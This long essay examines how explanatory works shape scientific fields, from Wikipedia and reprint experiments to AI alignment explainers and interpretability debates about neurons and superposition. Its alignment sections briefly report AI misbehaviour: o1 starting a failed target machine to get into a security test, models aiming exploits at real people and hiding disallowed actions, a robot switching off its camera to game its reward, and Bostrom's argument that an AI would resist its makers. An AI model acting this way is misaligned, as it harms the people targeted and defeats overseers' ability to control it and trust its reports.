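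Citation counts can overstate or understate a book's influence, which is why Bettencourt and colleagues relied on page-by-page counts of Feynman diagrams. Encyclopedias are an extreme case of undercounting. Thompson and Hanley's *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia* reports that only 0.01% of scientific articles cite Wikipedia directly, although 70% of the junior physicians in one survey had looked up medical information there in a given week. Universities tell researchers not to cite it. They also say that generally known facts need no citation, so a book can lose citations because its ideas have become common knowledge.

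Historians mostly study books that people remember. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018), a study of wartime publishing, Biasi and Moser looked up 2,130 Swiss books on chemistry and mathematics and found that only 23% had ever been cited. Even if most famous scientific books were clearly written, we would learn little about the value of clear writing unless we knew how many of the forgotten ones were clear too.

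When several people reach an idea at about the same time, as Feynman, Schwinger and Tomonaga did with quantum electrodynamics, someone else would probably have explained it before long even if the famous explanation had never been written.

A book and the changes that follow it may also share a cause, such as new funding or more students. Feynman diagrams first spread in particle and nuclear physics, which grew faster than any other part of physics after World War II.

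### How growth can look like influence

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in the year a book comes out and doubles in size every six years, about as fast as the number of American physics graduate students grew. The book explains a method that 2% of the field's papers use, both before and after the book's publication. These numbers are invented.

| Years since the book | Papers in the field | Papers using the method |
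|---|---|---|
| −12 | 250 | 5 |
| −6 | 500 | 10 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 12 | 4,000 | 80 |

On a graph, a method can seem to take off around the time of a book that had no effect on its use. For example, the yearly number of papers using the method might rise by 15 in the 12 years before the book and by 60 in the 12 years after.

Using the method's share of all papers, which stays at 2%, would solve the problem here, but a share can also rise without any influence from the book. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, used the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 to identify new ideas, and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on them. Suppose the method appears in 4% of papers by younger researchers and 1% of papers by older ones. If younger researchers write a third of the papers, the method's overall share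 is 2%. If the field expands and their portion of the papers rises to half, the method's share becomes 2.5%, which makes 100 papers in year 12 instead of 80, even though the book has influenced no one.

A better way to estimate a book's effect is to compare the method it explains with a similar one that nobody wrote a book about. If the first method goes from 20 papers to 150 while the second goes from 20 to 100 over the same 12 years, the book may be responsible for 50 of the first method's 130 additional papers. Economists call this difference in differences. It works only if the two methods would have grown equally without the book.

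### What would have happened without the work

Judging whether an expository work moved a field means estimating what would have happened without it, and how much later. Many ideas would have spread anyway, so the length of the delay matters.

Suppose the number of people using a method doubles every three years, and a book brings that growth forward by three years. Until the field runs out of new users, the method has twice as many users at any time as it would have had without the book. The book has saved the field only three years, though, and the difference in users disappears once everyone who needs the method has it.

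The answer also depends on what else we imagine removing along with the work. If Dyson had not written his two papers in 1949, he could still have taught the diagrams to the other young theorists in Oppenheimer's office. If Samuelson had not written *Economics*, colleges could have used Tarshis's textbook, although critics might still have driven that book out of classrooms. We should compare a work with the explanation people would have used instead, which may have been nearly as good.

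Researchers can't rerun the history of a science without one of its books, but they have studied cases in which chance, a strike or a war affected which works scientists were likely to read.

### The Wikipedia experiment

Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley tested the effect of explanations with a randomised experiment. They took chemistry topics from textbooks and course outlines at leading universities and found that Wikipedia covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of those at master's level. PhD students then wrote 43 articles, averaging about 240 words, on missing topics such as the synthesis of hydrastine, a plant compound.

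Thompson and Hanley chose about half of the articles at random and put them on Wikipedia in January 2015. They withheld the rest until the experiment ended. By February 2017 the pages with the new material had more than two million views.

Thompson and Hanley looked for an effect by comparing the wording of the articles with that of papers in 50 leading chemistry journals. Their measure of similarity treats each text as a list of word counts and gives more weight to rare words. It runs from 0% for two texts with no words in common to 100% for two with the same words in the same proportions. They compared papers from the six months before an article went up with papers from a six-month period starting three months after.

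The papers became less similar to the articles that were not on Wikipedia, by 0.077 percentage points. This is normal, because the language of a science changes and moves away from any fixed text. But the papers became more similar to the articles on Wikipedia, by 0.041 points. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

0.041 − (−0.077) = 0.118 percentage points

According to their simulations, this means an article changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in the papers. Without the control group, they would have seen only the 0.041 and missed about two-thirds of the effect. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore understate influence as well as exaggerate it.

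The effect was largest in papers already close to an article's topic. It appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but Thompson and Hanley found no clear effect in methods sections. They point out that chemists had probably planned most of the experiments in these papers before the articles appeared, so the result doesn't show that explanations cannot change methods.

Papers cited in the new Wikipedia articles received about 21% more citations than papers cited in the control articles, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment also included 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics that economists use, but too few people read them for any effect to be measurable. The chemistry articles had more than 30 times as many views.

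Because Thompson and Hanley assigned the articles at random, field growth and new discoveries should have affected both groups alike. Their study is therefore the best evidence that an explanation can change what scientists write. However, it covers only 43 short articles in one science, and only papers published within nine months of those articles. Similar wording is also a limited measure of influence. Psychologists kept using Shannon's word "bit" after most of them had stopped calculating entropies, and a text comparison might have counted that as success.

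### The newspaper strike

Medical papers that newspapers cover tend to get more citations. The publicity may cause this, or journalists may choose papers that scientists would have cited anyway.

David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, and three colleagues found a way to separate these explanations. According to a university press release, UCSD (1991), they compared 1979 *New England Journal of Medicine* papers that *The New York Times* had covered with papers of the same type in the same issue that it had not covered. The covered papers received 73% more citations in the first year, and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

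They then looked at a strike at the newspaper from August to November 1978, when the *Times* printed a reduced edition for the record but did not sell it. Its journalists still chose medical papers to write about, but the public could not read the stories. If journalists were just good at spotting important papers, the ones they chose during the strike should also have received extra citations. Phillips concluded that those papers had not, and that publicity explained the difference in 1979.

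The design is clever, but three months of one journal provide few papers. *How open science helps researchers succeed* describes the study as small and the evidence that news coverage increases citations as tentative. In a small sample, chance can hide a real advantage. The journalists may also have chosen papers differently for a short edition that nobody would buy.

Later studies had no strike to use for comparison. *How do the media report cancer research?*, a study of the BBC's website, says this made it harder to know how many citations the papers would have received without coverage. Anderson, Odom and colleagues (2020), in *A case study exploring associations between popular media attention of scientific research*, examined about 800 papers and tried to control for the reputations of the scientists and journals, but journalists may notice promise in a paper that such measures miss.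 Fanelli (2013) found that the effect of coverage on citations was strongest for English-language media and mostly local for media in other languages, and that papers with a press release did not get significantly more citations overall.

A news story can bring a paper to a doctor's attention, but it rarely teaches the doctor much. These studies therefore measure the effect of being noticed, which a book also needs, and provide little evidence about the value of explaining something well.

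### Cheap reprints of German books

During the Second World War, the American government seized German-owned copyrights and let American publishers reprint scientific books. Biasi and Moser studied 334 of these books, 274 on chemistry and 60 on mathematics. The average price fell by 25%. Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry went from $2,000 a set to $400, and the publisher sold more than 600 sets.

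The reprints were exact copies, nearly all in German, which most scientists could still read. Because the books became cheaper while their content stayed the same, Biasi and Moser could study the effect of access by itself. They first compared English-language publications, whose authors were most likely to benefit from the reprints, with publications in other languages.

| Language of the citing publication | Citations per book per year, to 1941 | Citations per book per year, after 1941 |
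|---|---|---|
| English | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Before the reprints, English-language citations and citations in other languages followed almost the same trend. Afterward, English-language citations rose by about 0.21 more than the others, an increase equal to 80% of their earlier level.

American science grew quickly after the war, so English-language citations might have risen anyway. Biasi and Moser therefore made a second comparison, with German-language books whose copyrights belonged to Swiss publishers. Americans could not reprint these books because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that English-language citations increased by 67%.

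Other evidence suggests that access was the reason. By 1956 both rich and poor libraries had the reprinted books, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists who worked within 25 miles of a library with a reprint. They also rose more in mathematics than in chemistry, perhaps because chemists need laboratories as well as books. The reprints also provide rare evidence of an effect on recruitment that does not depend on anyone's memory. Universities near the reprints went on to produce more mathematics PhDs than those further away, although the two groups had followed similar trends before.

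The effect took time. Library lending cards show that scientists first borrowed the reprints in about 1946 and that the number of first loans peaked around 1955. If expository works generally take this long, Thompson and Hanley's nine months would have shown only the beginning of an effect.

The main weakness is that publishers chose which books to reprint and probably picked those they expected to sell. Biasi and Moser tried to correct for this by matching the reprints with Swiss books on similar subjects and with similar earlier citations, but the matched group included only 39 Swiss books, against 214 reprints. They also counted only citations to the German originals, which people often stopped citing once an English translation came out, so the true effect may be larger.

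Many of the books were also not expository in the usual sense. Chemists use Beilstein's handbook, for example, to look up compounds. The study is good evidence that cheaper books change research, but it does not compare good explanations with bad ones.

### What reviews do to the papers they cite

McMahan and McFarland (2021) report in *Creative Destruction* that review articles, which summarise recent research on a topic, generally draw readers away from the papers they describe. The two researchers collected 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016 and looked at what happened to those cited in *Annual Reviews*, a series of journals that invite experts to survey their fields.

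Most papers are cited less often as they age, so McMahan and McFarland estimated how many citations each paper would have received each year if no review had cited it. They fitted their model to a sample of about 144,000 articles and accounted for factors including a paper's age, length and journal. They also accounted for how often other authors cited the paper together with papers that reviews had cited, since this suggests how likely a review was to cite it too.

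They estimated that a paper's first appearance in a review reduced its citations by about 11% in every later year. The effect varied widely. For the typical paper that had actually appeared in a review, the predicted loss was nearly 40%, but about 30% of these papers were predicted to gain at least slightly. Most papers lose citations because later authors cite the review instead. The papers that gain tend to connect separate groups of research on the topic, and after the review, other authors treat these few papers as representing the whole topic.

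Citations can be a misleading measure of an expository work's influence. If a review gains 50 citations and the papers it summarises lose 50, scientists may be doing the same research as before and just citing a different source for it. For years physicists cited Dyson's papers more often than Feynman's, perhaps in some cases only because Dyson's were a convenient reference for the diagrams.

But reviews may also affect how scientists think about a topic. Someone who learns the topic from a review will see the few connecting papers as central and may never read the rest. Thompson and Hanley found that the wording of chemistry papers shifted towards new review articles somewhat more than towards new Wikipedia articles, while ordinary research papers had relatively little effect. However, neither result comes from an experiment. Experts may tend to write reviews when a topic is settling down,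 and its older papers might have lost citations anyway.

### Grades of evidence

None of these researchers measured the effect of a famous book, but their methods suggest how to grade evidence about one. Each claimed effect needs its own grade, because strong evidence that a book recruited people would not show that it changed their methods.

- **Weak:** Tributes from decades later, sales figures and total citations are weak evidence, and so is any rise in activity after publication without a comparison. They are compatible with a large effect, but we would often see them if the book had done nothing. Most of the tributes to *What Is Life?* belong here.
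- **Moderate:** Private statements from the time are better, such as Crick's 1953 letter to Schrödinger. So are counts of what researchers did, adjusted for the growth of the field, and records of who learned a method from whom, such as Kaiser's for the diagrams. Dates can also count against a claim, as Olazaran's do for the story that *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Large statistical studies like McMahan and McFarland's are moderate evidence too, because they can adjust only for things that somebody has measured.
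- **Strong:** The best evidence comes from chance or an outside event that gives some researchers access to a work and not others, when the two groups were developing similarly beforehand. The researchers with access should then do something different, such as use a new method or enter a new field, and the difference should be larger where access improved more. Thompson and Hanley have the best assignment, because it was random, while Biasi and Moser have better outcomes, because they followed researchers for decades and looked at PhDs as well as citations. Among the famous cases, the closest is the Soviet physicists' isolation, but it tells us more about the value of a teacher than about the value of Dyson's text.

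## How explanations of AI alignment have gained influence

Most of the evidence about what drew people into AI alignment comes from asking them. Like the tributes to *What Is Life?*, it therefore rarely covers people who read the same books and did something else. But people were usually asked within a few years of entering the field, rather than decades later, and some surveys also asked about other influences.

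Two works come up repeatedly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the Sequences, several hundred blog posts about reasoning and AI, mostly between 2006 and 2009. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. The machine could reach almost any goal more easily if it had more resources and stayed switched on, so it would have a reason to resist its makers.

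### What people say brought them in

Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, surveyed up to 217 people between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, who wrote up the results, says most were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to benefit the far future. Such work includes AI alignment, but also subjects such as preventing catastrophic pandemics.

The questionnaire listed 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People rated how much each had helped or hindered them, then listed the three that had the "biggest positive impact" on them. An open question let them name anything else that had mattered, including individuals.

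| | Share of credit among the 34 items | Share when individuals are included |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Books, blogs and other writing | 20–30% | about 15% |
| Groups and discussion forums | 10–20% | about 10% |
| Direct contact with particular people | not listed | about 30% |

The works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the seven items that did well under several ways of scoring the answers. Rose concludes that some individuals' writing mattered as much as whole organisations. But each item covered everything the author had written, so the figures don't measure the influence of *Superintelligence* or the Sequences separately. The categories also overlap, because Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, another of the seven, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also on the list, reaches many people through its articles.

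Some of the writing also put people off. Organisations and works associated with the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts, tended to get negative responses more often than the others. The survey would have missed anyone they had driven away completely.

Individual histories show how the influences combine. Of eleven safety researchers interviewed in the early 2020s, three named *Superintelligence* as especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, and three named 80,000 Hours. Alex Turner read *Superintelligence* in 2017 during a PhD in AI, then changed his research topic and his supervisor. Ondrej Bajgar started studying machine learning after reading a popular online article about AI, but began to worry about safety only later, while working at IBM, when he saw at conferences how quickly the field was moving.

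*Superintelligence* may also have brought people in through its effect on funding. In a 2016 summary, Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, gave the book's reception as one reason he had stopped doubting that AI risk deserved support. His change of mind was a major factor in the organisation's decision to fund the subject. Because the book helped to produce some of the field's funding, growth credited to funding may be partly due to the book.

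### How fast the field grew

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that in 2022 the field had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in policy and other non-technical work. For 2025 it estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. By 2026 research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates a year, though not all of them will find jobs in the field.

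Technical work started growing faster in about 2020, six years after *Superintelligence* and two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Non-technical work sped up in about 2023, which fits the release of ChatGPT better. However, the analysis assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. An organisation that started with two people in 2020 and has 40 today counts as having had 40 since 2020, so some hiring that followed ChatGPT may appear to have come before it. One reader who was around in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then working on extinction-level AI risks, compared with about 50 in the model. The author agreed that 50 was too high.

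AI as a whole was also growing. The analysis puts growth in technical safety staff at 21% a year, while a commenter estimated 30–40% for the people making AI more capable. If the second figure is 35%, the ratio of safety researchers to the others falls by about 42% in five years:

(1.21 / 1.35)⁵ ≈ 0.58

The explainers may have helped the field grow, but judging by these figures, they did not bring in a rising share of AI researchers. Funding, ChatGPT and visible progress in AI could each explain much of the increase in absolute numbers, and nobody has found a comparison group that would separate their effects.

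### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

Bostrom wrote as a philosopher about machines that did not exist. In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some of the same worries as problems in machine learning. They said little about superintelligence. Their running example was an office cleaning robot:

| Problem | What could go wrong |
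|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | It gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera |
| Scalable oversight | It cannot ask a person about every object before throwing it away |
| Safe exploration | It tries out a new mopping technique on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | It uses habits from an office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

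A machine learning researcher could work on any of these without an opinion about human extinction. Dobzhansky had done something similar for naturalists.

Experiments on the listed problems soon followed. In 2017 DeepMind researchers published a set of small simulated worlds for testing several of them, including side effects and safe exploration. The same year Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which behaviour was better. People judged less than 1% of what the robots did, so the method was a partial answer to scalable oversight. But Christiano and Amodei had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and they might have done this work without publishing a list first.

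The paper's vocabulary lasted. The 2025 growth analysis uses "scalable oversight" as an ordinary name for a kind of safety research. That is better evidence of influence than the survival of Shannon's "bit" in psychology, because researchers still work on the problem the phrase describes.

Vael Gates, who had interviewed about 100 AI researchers, and a colleague tested several introductions to AI safety on machine learning researchers. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022) reports the responses of 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical ones. Essays by Steinhardt came first, and a piece by John Schulman was also in the upper group. Both men had co-written *Concrete Problems*, which was not included in the test. Introductions by Christiano,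 Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith were popular among effective altruists, but Cotra's and Carlsmith's did badly with the researchers.

A researcher can like an essay without changing their mind. Readers pointed out that Steinhardt's essays barely mention alignment, so a researcher could agree with all of them and carry on as before. Gates's own talk was still well received, though it dealt with alignment and extinction throughout. The participants may also have been influenced by the authors' names, which Gates did not hide.

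Many AI researchers still do not know the older arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's point about resources and being switched off. Some of the rest may have known the idea without the name.

### Research debt and the Circuits articles

Olah's idea of research debt, the field's own argument for exposition, comes from a 2017 essay he wrote with Shan Carter. They compared reaching the edge of a subject to climbing a mountain with no path, which every newcomer has to climb again. They blamed the difficulty on poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation. An explanation takes one person's time but saves many people's. If clearer notation takes an author 200 hours and saves each reader five, it has saved as much time as it took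 after 40 readers, but the benefit goes to them rather than the author. Olah and Carter wanted research institutions to treat explanation as work that deserves credit.

Olah followed this advice in interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. The Circuits articles, which Olah and colleagues began publishing in Distill in 2020, analysed a network that identifies objects in photographs. One of its units responds to cars. The weights leading into this unit make it switch on when earlier units detect windows at the top of an area and wheels at the bottom. The articles included interactive pictures that let readers inspect such connections themselves.

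*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, extended the approach to language models. These models contain attention heads, parts that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Elhage and colleagues studied simplified models with at most two layers of heads. If we hold fixed where each head looks, the output is a sum with one term for every route that information can take. With 12 heads in each layer, we get the routes by multiplying out

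(1 + a₁ + … + a₁₂)(1 + b₁ + … + b₁₂)

where each a or b stands for a head and 1 stands for skipping that layer. This gives 169 terms, of which one is the direct route, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. A researcher can study the terms separately, much as a physicist takes one Feynman diagram at a time.

Some two-head routes help the model predict repeated text. Suppose "Mrs Okafor" appears in a text and the model later reads "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer has marked each word with the word before it. A head in the second layer looks for a word marked "Mrs", finds "Okafor" and predicts it. Elhage and colleagues called this second kind of head an induction head, and their paper, like Dyson's second, reported a discovery as well as giving an explanation.

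### Tutorials, exercises and mentors

Nanda later wrote tutorials and TransformerLens, free software that lets people load a language model, record its internal values, change one and see how the output changes. ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, has exercises with solutions in which participants build a small language model and look for induction heads.

After introductory courses, newcomers can apply to MATS, a research fellowship that pairs them with experienced researchers. It advises applicants to take technical courses such as ARENA, and *Applying to MATS* describes the ideal applicant as knowing roughly what an introductory course on AI safety teaches. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, the fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and about 75% of fellows stay for another 6 to 12 months.

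| | Feynman diagrams | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the main instructions | Dyson, who had not invented the diagrams | Mostly people who had developed the methods |
| Why learners could trust the method | Dyson's proof covered every diagram in electrodynamics | Experiments support it for particular networks |
| How they could check their work | They compared answers with colleagues | They can run the code and read the solutions |
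| Where they learned in person | The Institute for Advanced Study, usually for two years | Fellowships such as MATS, usually for under 18 months |
| Where they went next | Universities, where they taught students | Mostly AI safety organisations and AI companies |

The biggest difference is that software lets people check their work and learn alone some of what a physicist needed a colleague for. The three young physicists who got three different answers in 1950 had to find the mistake by exchanging letters. Someone who misunderstands an induction head can switch it off and immediately see whether the model's prediction changes. Software helps less with choosing questions worth asking, a skill AI safety researchers call "research taste" and often learn from a mentor.

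Mentors are scarce. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, with some 100 mentors per group. In its survey of 123 former fellows in late 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them professional contacts, and 21 that a mentor had given them a reference. Better skills were the most common answer, but the other three concern getting a job rather than learning a method. Oppenheimer's postdocs presumably gained the same advantages in finding work, which is one reason to be careful about crediting their careers to what Dyson taught them.

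*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 current and former fellows from nine programmes and finds that around 80% of the former fellows still work in AI safety, a result its author calls preliminary. Since the programmes choose people who already want such careers, many would probably be working in the field without the fellowship. Mentors at MATS rank their applicants, so a researcher could get much closer to a natural experiment by comparing the last people accepted with the first on the waiting list.

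A count like Kaiser's, showing which authors used these interpretability methods and who taught those authors, would also help. Without one, the case for method transfer rests mainly on how closely the articles, software and exercises fit together. This is good evidence that people learn the techniques, but it does not show how many would have learned them from the articles alone.

### Two works for the public in 2025

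In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses its makers. The project has since moved its forecasts later, according to FutureSearch, which helped with the original ones. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superhuman AI.

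*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both found large audiences. In its first few weeks, *AI 2027* had almost a million visitors and 166,000 people watched one interview about it, according to the AI Futures Project, whose members also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, according to Barnes & Noble, though this slightly overstates interest in it because supporters had organised to get it onto the list. *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explained that American orders counted most and that buying about ten copies was fine, but that the lists might penalise orders of more than 50.

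People in government noticed too. Vice President JD Vance told the journalist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique that quotes the interview, argues that people widely took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, not about unsafe AI. If so, *AI 2027* had the same trouble as Drexler's "nanotechnology", and its readers in power may have drawn an unintended conclusion. Former American security officials endorsed the book, and *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviewed it for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

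Evidence that either work changed what researchers do is much harder to find. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how it could tell. An employee called the book a "slam dunk" but offered no measure of its success. The month after the book came out, Karanam reported on a survey of more than 4,000 researchers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the title's question with "our survey suggests not". The survey came too soon to reveal any effect of the book, but it shows how many researchers were still unpersuaded. Since Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the research, new laws would be a fairer test of their success than new alignment researchers.

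The best measurement so far comes from a talk about the book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after the talk. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies went largely unhindered, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

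The newcomers' initial estimates were no lower than the experts', so they were not simply catching up. But Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, there was no comparison group, and people who have just heard an hour of argument may give the answer they think the speaker wants. Ten experts are also too few to show much. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone intended to change jobs or research topics.

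## Why explanations of AI alignment lose influence

AI has changed so quickly that some explanations of AI alignment looked out of date within a few years. An explanation can lose influence because someone shows that it is wrong, because researchers turn to other problems, or because its ideas have become common knowledge. The last two reasons don't count against its argument.

### Machines with a fixed goal

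The paperclip example describes a machine that compares its possible actions and takes whichever leads to the most paperclips. When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, this was a reasonable guess about future AI, since chess programs already searched for the highest-scoring moves. Language models instead start by learning to predict text. Nobody writes a goal into them, and the same model may argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in the next.

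Alex Turner, who had changed his PhD topic after reading *Superintelligence*, became one of the critics. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reward during training strengthens whatever habits led to it, which does not necessarily mean that the trained model will pursue reward.

Some people expected trained AIs to have hidden bad goals because far more possible goals are bad than good, and an AI with a bad goal might still behave well during training. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees ten new photographs. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label them, all compatible with the training examples, and only one is completely right. Real networks do much better than 1 in 1,024 because training favours some solutions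 over others. So counting possible goals isn't enough to predict which one an AI will learn, but this doesn't show that training favours good goals.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI can be dangerous even if nobody writes down a goal for it. Developers train AIs to succeed at hard tasks, which often takes persistence, and an AI that keeps getting around obstacles behaves as if it wants something, whatever is happening inside it. One of their examples is a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found another way in, started the target itself and got the answer.

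They also argue that developers cannot choose what an AI will want. People evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. If an AI's wants are similarly far from what its developers intended, Bostrom's point about resources still applies. However, developers can repeatedly test and retrain a model with a purpose in mind, which evolution could not do.

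Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that models can develop goals nobody gave them. But it does not show a model pursuing the same aim across many situations, as a machine that set out to gather resources would have to. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that consistency to come with greater ability, so a fair test is whether models' aims become more consistent as they improve.

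The evidence that this dispute reduced the older explainers' influence is anecdotal, and Turner is one of the clearer cases. Samuelson's 45-degree diagram had similar trouble when prices and unemployment began to rise together, because it could not show both rising at once.

### Superposition

The image network in the Circuits articles had a neuron that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard explained this by proposing that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of the concepts are present at once, which they called superposition.

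One of their examples squeezes five concepts into two numbers. If the concepts often occur together, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. If they are rare, it can keep all five as arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart. To check for a concept, it measures how far the stored arrow points in that concept's direction. It then subtracts a fixed amount and treats anything negative as zero. In a simplified version, the readings are:

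| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Concept 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 is present | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After subtracting 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 are present | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| After subtracting 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets the first case right. In the second, it reports concept 2, which is absent. But if each concept is independently present 1% of the time, two or more occur together only about 0.1% of the time, so such mistakes are rare. Each of the two stored numbers also responds to several unrelated concepts, like the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

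If real networks work this way, studying neurons one by one is unpromising. Many researchers instead trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that represent the first network's activity as a combination of a few concepts from a long learned list. A researcher discussing *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 Anthropic paper that used the method, wrote that sparse autoencoders had "significantly shaped the research of the field". That is one person's account, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also say that few of today's interpretability tools are built on neurons.

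### The case for neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had worked on the Circuits articles, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah had found a circuit in which a car concept seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they took it as a sign of superposition. Cammarata never saw another circuit like it, and now says that no later part of the network reads the combination.

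The last layer of that image network had almost no neurons that people could understand. Cammarata retrained it with later design improvements, using the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate units, and estimates that about 90% of these units have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that look muddled gained their uses step by step, each growing out of the one before. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and admits that the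 percentages depend on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

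Other studies have had similar results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do. In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied raised one model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

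*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The paper also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a part of their model that is always on. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the neurons rather than 8%. So there may be many neurons to interpret, but inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether each one has a single job.

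### How far the two accounts conflict

The toy model shows that a network can use superposition under certain conditions, and nothing in the 2026 work contradicts that. Cammarata denies that superposition explains why some neurons in real networks respond to several concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that there are other explanations. For instance, a network might store two concepts at right angles to each other, but tilted 45 degrees from its two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

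In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that this kind of compression would cause too much interference in the neurons themselves. Linsefors does expect it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to, where there is much more need to save space.

The accounts conflict over method. Someone who accepts Cammarata's case can start with the neurons, while someone who accepts the older account must first train a second network. *Perceptrons* left a similar division, since its theorems about single-layer networks remained true after Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper ones proved wrong.

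Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its aim of breaking networks down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey attributes this to more urgent work, such as finding out why models misbehave and detecting bad intentions that they do not write down. The change takes attention away from both Cammarata's programme and sparse autoencoders, but does not refute either. Neurons may still be useful for this more urgent work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

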